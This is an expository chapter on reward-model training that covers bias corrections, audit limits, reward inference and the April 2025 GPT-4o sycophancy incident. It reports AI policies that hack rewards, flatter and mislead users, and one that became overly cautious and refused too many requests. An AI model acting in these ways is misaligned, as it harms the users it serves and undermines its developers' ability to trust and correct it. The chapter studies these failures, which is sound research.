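Training a policy on a reward is an intervention. It changes which answers the policy produces, so it can expose links that no log of earlier answers contains. Suppose, as before, that the reward model gives a high score to answers that end by congratulating the user on a solved problem. The starting policy writes this ending once in a million answers, and the ending adds 3 points to the reward. The best policy multiplies the odds of the ending by exp(3/β):

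| Penalty weight β | Answers with the ending | Answers to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0001% | 3,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 7,400 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 20 |
| 0.2 | 77% | 3 |

Optimization is the main way to find unexercised pathways because nobody has to think of the ending in advance. Picking the highest-scoring of N sampled answers is a much weaker search, because it can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of N. With N = 32, the ending would still appear in no more than one in 31,000 selected answers.

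This evidence comes only after the developer has paid for a training run. If the policy is in use, users may encounter the pathway's effects before the developer does, as they did with the goblins. Strong optimization can also remove the variation it creates. Once every answer ends with congratulations, the feature is constant again, so the most informative answers come from checkpoints where only some do. Training changes many features at once. If answers become longer and more congratulatory and users solve fewer problems, comparing the policies from before and after training does not show which change was responsible. Once developers know which features changed, they can edit answers to vary each one separately and test its effect.

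The shift in behavior also contains information about the reward. If training moves two answers from equal odds to odds of 3 to 1, their rewards differ by β ln 3. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to infer a reward from only samples of the starting and trained policies. It trains a network to pick out the trained policy's answer from among answers by the starting policy. The network's scores correlated with the true rewards at 0.89 or higher, and policies trained on these scores won between 48% and 52% of their comparisons with the original trained policies.

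Beigi and colleagues look for the features behind reward hacking by selecting those that contribute at least two standard deviations more to the score on known hacking examples than they usually do. These features identified hacked answers with more than 90 percent precision. The method requires known examples of hacking, and several rewards could explain the same shift. It can show what training encouraged, but whether users benefited must be measured separately.

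### Corrections that move the problem

Suppose a trained policy pads its answers and the developer responds by subtracting points for length. The policy still maximizes whatever reward remains. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study corrections that shift optimization from one unwanted feature to another. Their standard correction fits the reward as a weighted sum of measured features on the audit distribution, then subtracts one term:

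r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is the feature to correct for, such as length, and gᵢ is its weight in the fit. Repeating the fit with r′ gives φᵢ a weight of zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. An audit of length will therefore always indicate that the correction worked.

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the best policies for r and r′. They check whether the average true reward (here, V) differs between the two, and whether the average of any other spurious feature does. A spurious feature is one that does not affect the true reward once the other features are known.

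| | Other spurious features stay the same | At least one changes |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises | success | contaminated success |
| True reward stays the same | no effect | neutral substitution |
| True reward falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

The right-hand column includes changes in either direction, so it covers more than the word "substitution" suggests. For example, a length correction that also made a policy less sycophantic would count as a contaminated success, although few developers would object to it.

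Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much or because the feature had some real value. To tell these apart, Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying several fractions of the subtracted term. If any fraction gives a higher true reward than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, removing the feature also removed something useful.

### What audit scores cannot show

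Their main theorem is that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish between success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audited answer. The proof keeps the audit data, the reward and the correction fixed, and changes only the initial policy.

Let the reward be L + C + Q, for length, confidence and quality, and let only quality matter to users. The three features are independent in the audit data, so the correction subtracts L and leaves C + Q. Now take four starting policies whose features all have mean 0 and variance 1 but correlate differently. With β = 1, removing L from the reward has these effects on the trained policy:

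| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

(In the original proof, length and confidence correlate positively where they correlate at all, so confidence falls instead of rising.)

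Average length falls by 1 in every row. The other changes depend on how the starting policy's answers vary, because the KL penalty is smaller for shifts in directions in which the answers' features already vary together. If a policy's long answers tend to be worse, rewarding length was lowering quality, and the correction helps. If they tend to be better, rewarding length was raising quality as a side effect. The audit data are the same in all four rows, so every audit score is the same, and adding more test cases or features to a benchmark of fixed answers would not change that.

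The one exception is when the audited answers come from the starting policy and the developer knows β. The developer can then predict how the trained policy will behave by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). This works badly when training favors answers that the starting policy hardly ever gives. In the earlier example, the response with the highest reward has a starting probability of one in a million. At β = 0.005, reweighting a log that misses this response would give a predicted average acceptability of 0.9, but the optimal policy's would be about 0.4.

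Many audit scores also miss changes in scale, because they record only which of two answers gets the higher reward. Halving every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. A policy that would have preferred one answer to another by 3 to 1 then prefers it by only 1.7 to 1. Corrections usually change the spread of the rewards, and this alone can change how a policy behaves. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread before and after correction.

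A companion theorem shows that adding data from the two trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart, given the true reward and a list of the spurious features. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by averages over those policies' answers, so anyone who can measure the averages can look up the outcome in the table. The conditions are hard to meet because the developer needs V for newly generated answers and has to know which features do not serve it. Ratings alone don't provide either.

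The conclusion also depends on which features the developer tracks. If length, confidence and sycophancy show no shift, the policy may still have shifted toward something else. Lamparth and colleagues point to *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), in which a policy trained with a length penalty became overly cautious and refused too many requests. A developer tracking only those three features could have missed this change. The result was qualitative, however, with no measured comparison to a policy trained without the penalty. Automated searches for biases can add features to the list, but someone still has to measure each one in the trained policy's answers.

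### A length penalty and an overconfident model

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty during training. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and used Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, the one that gave higher scores to answers with invented details. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens (word pieces) in an answer and trained four policies at each of three values of λ. They then asked the policies trivia questions from TriviaQA, which take free-form answers, and had them state how likely each answer was to be correct.

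| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The policies became more confident while giving more wrong answers. Their confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the training had fully succeeded.

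Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. The fall in accuracy is significant, but its size is uncertain because the 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. It is less clear that optimization shifted to confidence. Stated confidence rose by only four points, and the researchers did not test whether the reward model gave these policies more reward for sounding confident. The earlier finding that this reward model penalizes hedging makes such a shift plausible, because hedges are among the first things cut when an answer has to be short. But the penalty could also have damaged the policies' factual answers directly, which would be closer to overcorrection. Sycophancy did not change significantly, and the experiment did not measure refusals. It used one starting model, one reward model and one source of prompts.

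### Published corrections under selection

They also tested two published length corrections on five reward models, this time by picking the highest-scoring of several answers. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) fits a smooth curve of reward against length over all answers and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, this cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. That correlation pools answers to different prompts, however, while selection compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlations were:

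| Reward model | No correction | Curve subtracted | Length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 |

Subtracting the curve made all three Skywork models favor shorter answers and strengthened the AllenAI model's existing preference for them. The answers that the AllenAI model and Skywork-Qwen-8B selected with this correction won only 48.7 and 48.2 percent of length-controlled comparisons, respectively, against the answers they selected without it. The correction from Fein and colleagues, shown in the last column, brought every correlation closer to zero and improved the selected answers for four models, but the AllenAI model's win rate was only 46.2 percent. Even a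 correction that weakens the correlation with length can therefore make the selected answers worse.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, including the correction that Fein and Lamparth helped develop, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Twelve others report better policies but do not report how a stated list of other spurious features changed. The remaining 13, including Ng and colleagues' method for recovering hidden factors, do not measure the effect on a policy's true reward. None of the 30 measures the confidence of the trained policy's answers, and none provides enough evidence to certify a success, though some of the corrections may well have succeeded.

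Audits are still useful, since the theorem shows only that they can fail. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. A model's accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with its performance at selecting answers and 0.61 with its performance in reinforcement learning, as judged by the other reward models. An audit can rule out many poor reward models before anyone pays for a training run.

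### Changing one link and retraining

Comparing λ = 0 with λ = 8 involved changing one part of the reward and retraining with everything else fixed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of comparison into a general test. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. The test adds a node to the causal graph for each rule that generates a variable, such as how raters judge answers or how the policy writes them. An arrow runs from one rule to another if changing the first and retraining, with all other rules held fixed, would change the second.

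In the running example, suppose a policy trained on the learned reward writes long answers with bullets. The test would give these results:

| Change made before retraining | Effect on the new policy | What the policy was responding to |
|---|---|---|
| Raters ignore length, and the company refits the reward model | padding disappears | the link from length to approval |
| The reward model ignores bullets | extra bullets disappear | the link from bullets to the reward |
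| Good answers no longer solve problems, but ratings stay the same | none | not the link from quality to the outcome |

The last row is a thought experiment. The policy writes good answers only because raters approve of them, so the link from quality to V could disappear without changing the policy.

The test can also separate an incentive from a side effect. Wen and colleagues trained policies that later misled people. Retraining on the same reward model would have produced the same policies even if those people had been harder to fool. But harder-to-fool original raters would have led to a different reward model, and therefore different policies.

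Retraining is expensive, but one run per condition is not enough. Even with four runs at λ = 8, the interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 23 points wide. That much variation could easily hide a weak link, and an unchanged policy may mean only that the altered link was too small to matter at that β.

### Learning from strategic responses

The retraining test involves changing a link and observing how the policy responds. One can also publish a scoring rule, observe which features people change in response, and check whether the outcome changes. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can reveal which features affect the outcome. In its example, a student's grades and the make of car the parents drive to a visit day both predict success at university, but only grades contribute to it. If a university's formula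 gave weight to cars, families would rent expensive ones. Cars would then predict success less well, and the next version of the formula would give them less weight.

Their model works in rounds:

1. The learner publishes a weight for each feature.
2. Each person has a limited budget and spends it on the single feature that raises the score most for its cost.
3. The learner records everyone's changed features and true outcomes.
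4. After a batch of people, the learner fits a new linear regression to all the data so far and publishes the new weights.

Suppose that in a log of answers, the amount of research behind each answer always equals the number of sources it cites, and only research affects V. A score that gives each a weight of 0.5 predicts V perfectly, but so does any other pair of weights that adds up to 1, so more data from this log cannot identify the right pair. If citing sources takes less effort than doing research, writers respond to the score by each citing one extra source. The score then predicts that V will rise by 0.5, but V does not change. If there is no noise in the outcomes, the next regression gives research a weight of 1 and sources a weight of 0.

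The gaming that makes a reward unreliable thus also produces the data to repair it, but only for features that somebody changes. If a third feature also always equals research and nobody changes it, the regression cannot determine how to divide the weight between them. Bechavod and colleagues' first theorem therefore guarantees accurate weights only for features that people have changed, and the accuracy improves as more people change them.

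The process can also get stuck. Suppose two independent features are equally easy to change, and a unit of the first adds 1 to the outcome while a unit of the second adds 2. Everyone starts with zero of both. If the first published weights favor the first feature, everyone invests only in that one, so the data contain no information about the second. Any weight on the second feature then fits the data equally well, and a common convention is to choose the smallest weights that fit, which are 1 and 0. Everyone invests in the first feature again, so the data never reveal the second feature's larger effect.

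Bechavod and colleagues solve this by breaking ties in the opposite way, putting a large weight on directions that the data do not cover. This gives people a reason to try those directions, and with enough people per round, their responses cover all d features after at most d rounds. The error in the weights then shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people. For a reward model, this means deliberately rewarding features of unknown value. That may be acceptable when the feature is the number of sources, but not when it involves commands that alter a user's computer, so such rounds would often have to run in a test environment.

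Two conditions matter most when the responder is a language model. First, the changes must be real. A student who cheats raises a test score without learning anything, so data on cheating cannot show whether learning matters. Similarly, if a policy has learned to make answers look well researched and the log records only appearances, research will seem worthless. Second, the learner must observe the true outcome. If the company refits its reward to approval rather than the true outcome, bullets will lose their weight but length will keep it, as with invariant methods.

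The model also assumes that effects are linear and that changing one feature doesn't change the others. Training a policy violates the second assumption because it changes many features together.

### Product experiments as instruments

Companies with many users already collect outcome data through A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product and compare the results. Each test yields an effect on approval and, if the company records it, an effect on the outcome. A collection of tests can then show whether changes that raise approval also tend to raise V. In the running example, four tests would give these results:

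| Change tested | Effect on approval | Effect on problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points more good answers | +5 points | +8 points |
| All answers long | +10 points | 0 |
| Bullets in all answers | 0 | 0 |
| A command in all answers that halves the chance of success | 0 | −25 points |

A natural summary of the tests is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin, with approval on the horizontal axis and solved problems on the vertical axis. The slope is 1.11 points of solved problems per point of approval for nine tests of better answers and one of longer answers, but 0.32 for one test of each. It depends on what the company has tended to test. It would be the effect of approval itself only if every change worked through approval alone, which cannot be true of a thumbs up. Nine successful tests of better answers are weak evidence about a policy that discovers padding, and the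 command that harms users would not change the proxy.

Small effects also cause bias. *Learning Causal Effects from Many Randomized Experiments Using Regularized Instrumental Variables* (2018), by Peysakhovich and Eckles, uses the groups in a large collection of tests as instruments and shows that the standard method, two-stage least squares, is biased even with infinitely many experiments. If a thousand tests change nothing, one group in each test will still have received slightly better answers by chance, so it will have both more approval and more solved problems. In the running example's log, users who gave a thumbs up had solved their problem 40 percentage points more often than the others. The slope across the thousand tests would therefore be about 0.40, the same as the correlation in the log. Peysakhovich and Eckles reduce the bias with a form of regularization that discards weak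 experiments. Another remedy is to measure approval in one half of the users and outcomes in the other, so that chance differences in one half do not carry over to the other.

Companies use proxies because the outcomes they care about respond slowly and vary a lot. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Richardson, Zito and colleagues, 2023) looks for combinations of short-term measurements that react clearly to a change and agree with the main long-term metric. In experiments on a large industrial recommendation system, the resulting proxies were eight times as sensitive as the main metric and consistently moved in the same direction. A developer could choose a reward in the same way. But those experiments tested changes that engineers had proposed, and training a policy to maximize the proxy will search much harder for changes that raise the proxy without raising the main metric.

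### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An A/B test that measures only approval can make a rater bias look like an improvement. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to the company's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

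The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted a rater bias: user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. Because the update combined several changes, no one could tell from its release how much the thumbs data contributed. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal but with the other changes would have tested this directly.

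Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation among its release checks, and it went ahead. The A/B tests were randomized, so confounding does not explain the mistake. The tests probably measured correctly whether people liked the new model. To learn whether the model was good for them, OpenAI would have needed a different measurement, such as asking users some weeks later whether they regretted a decision the model had encouraged.
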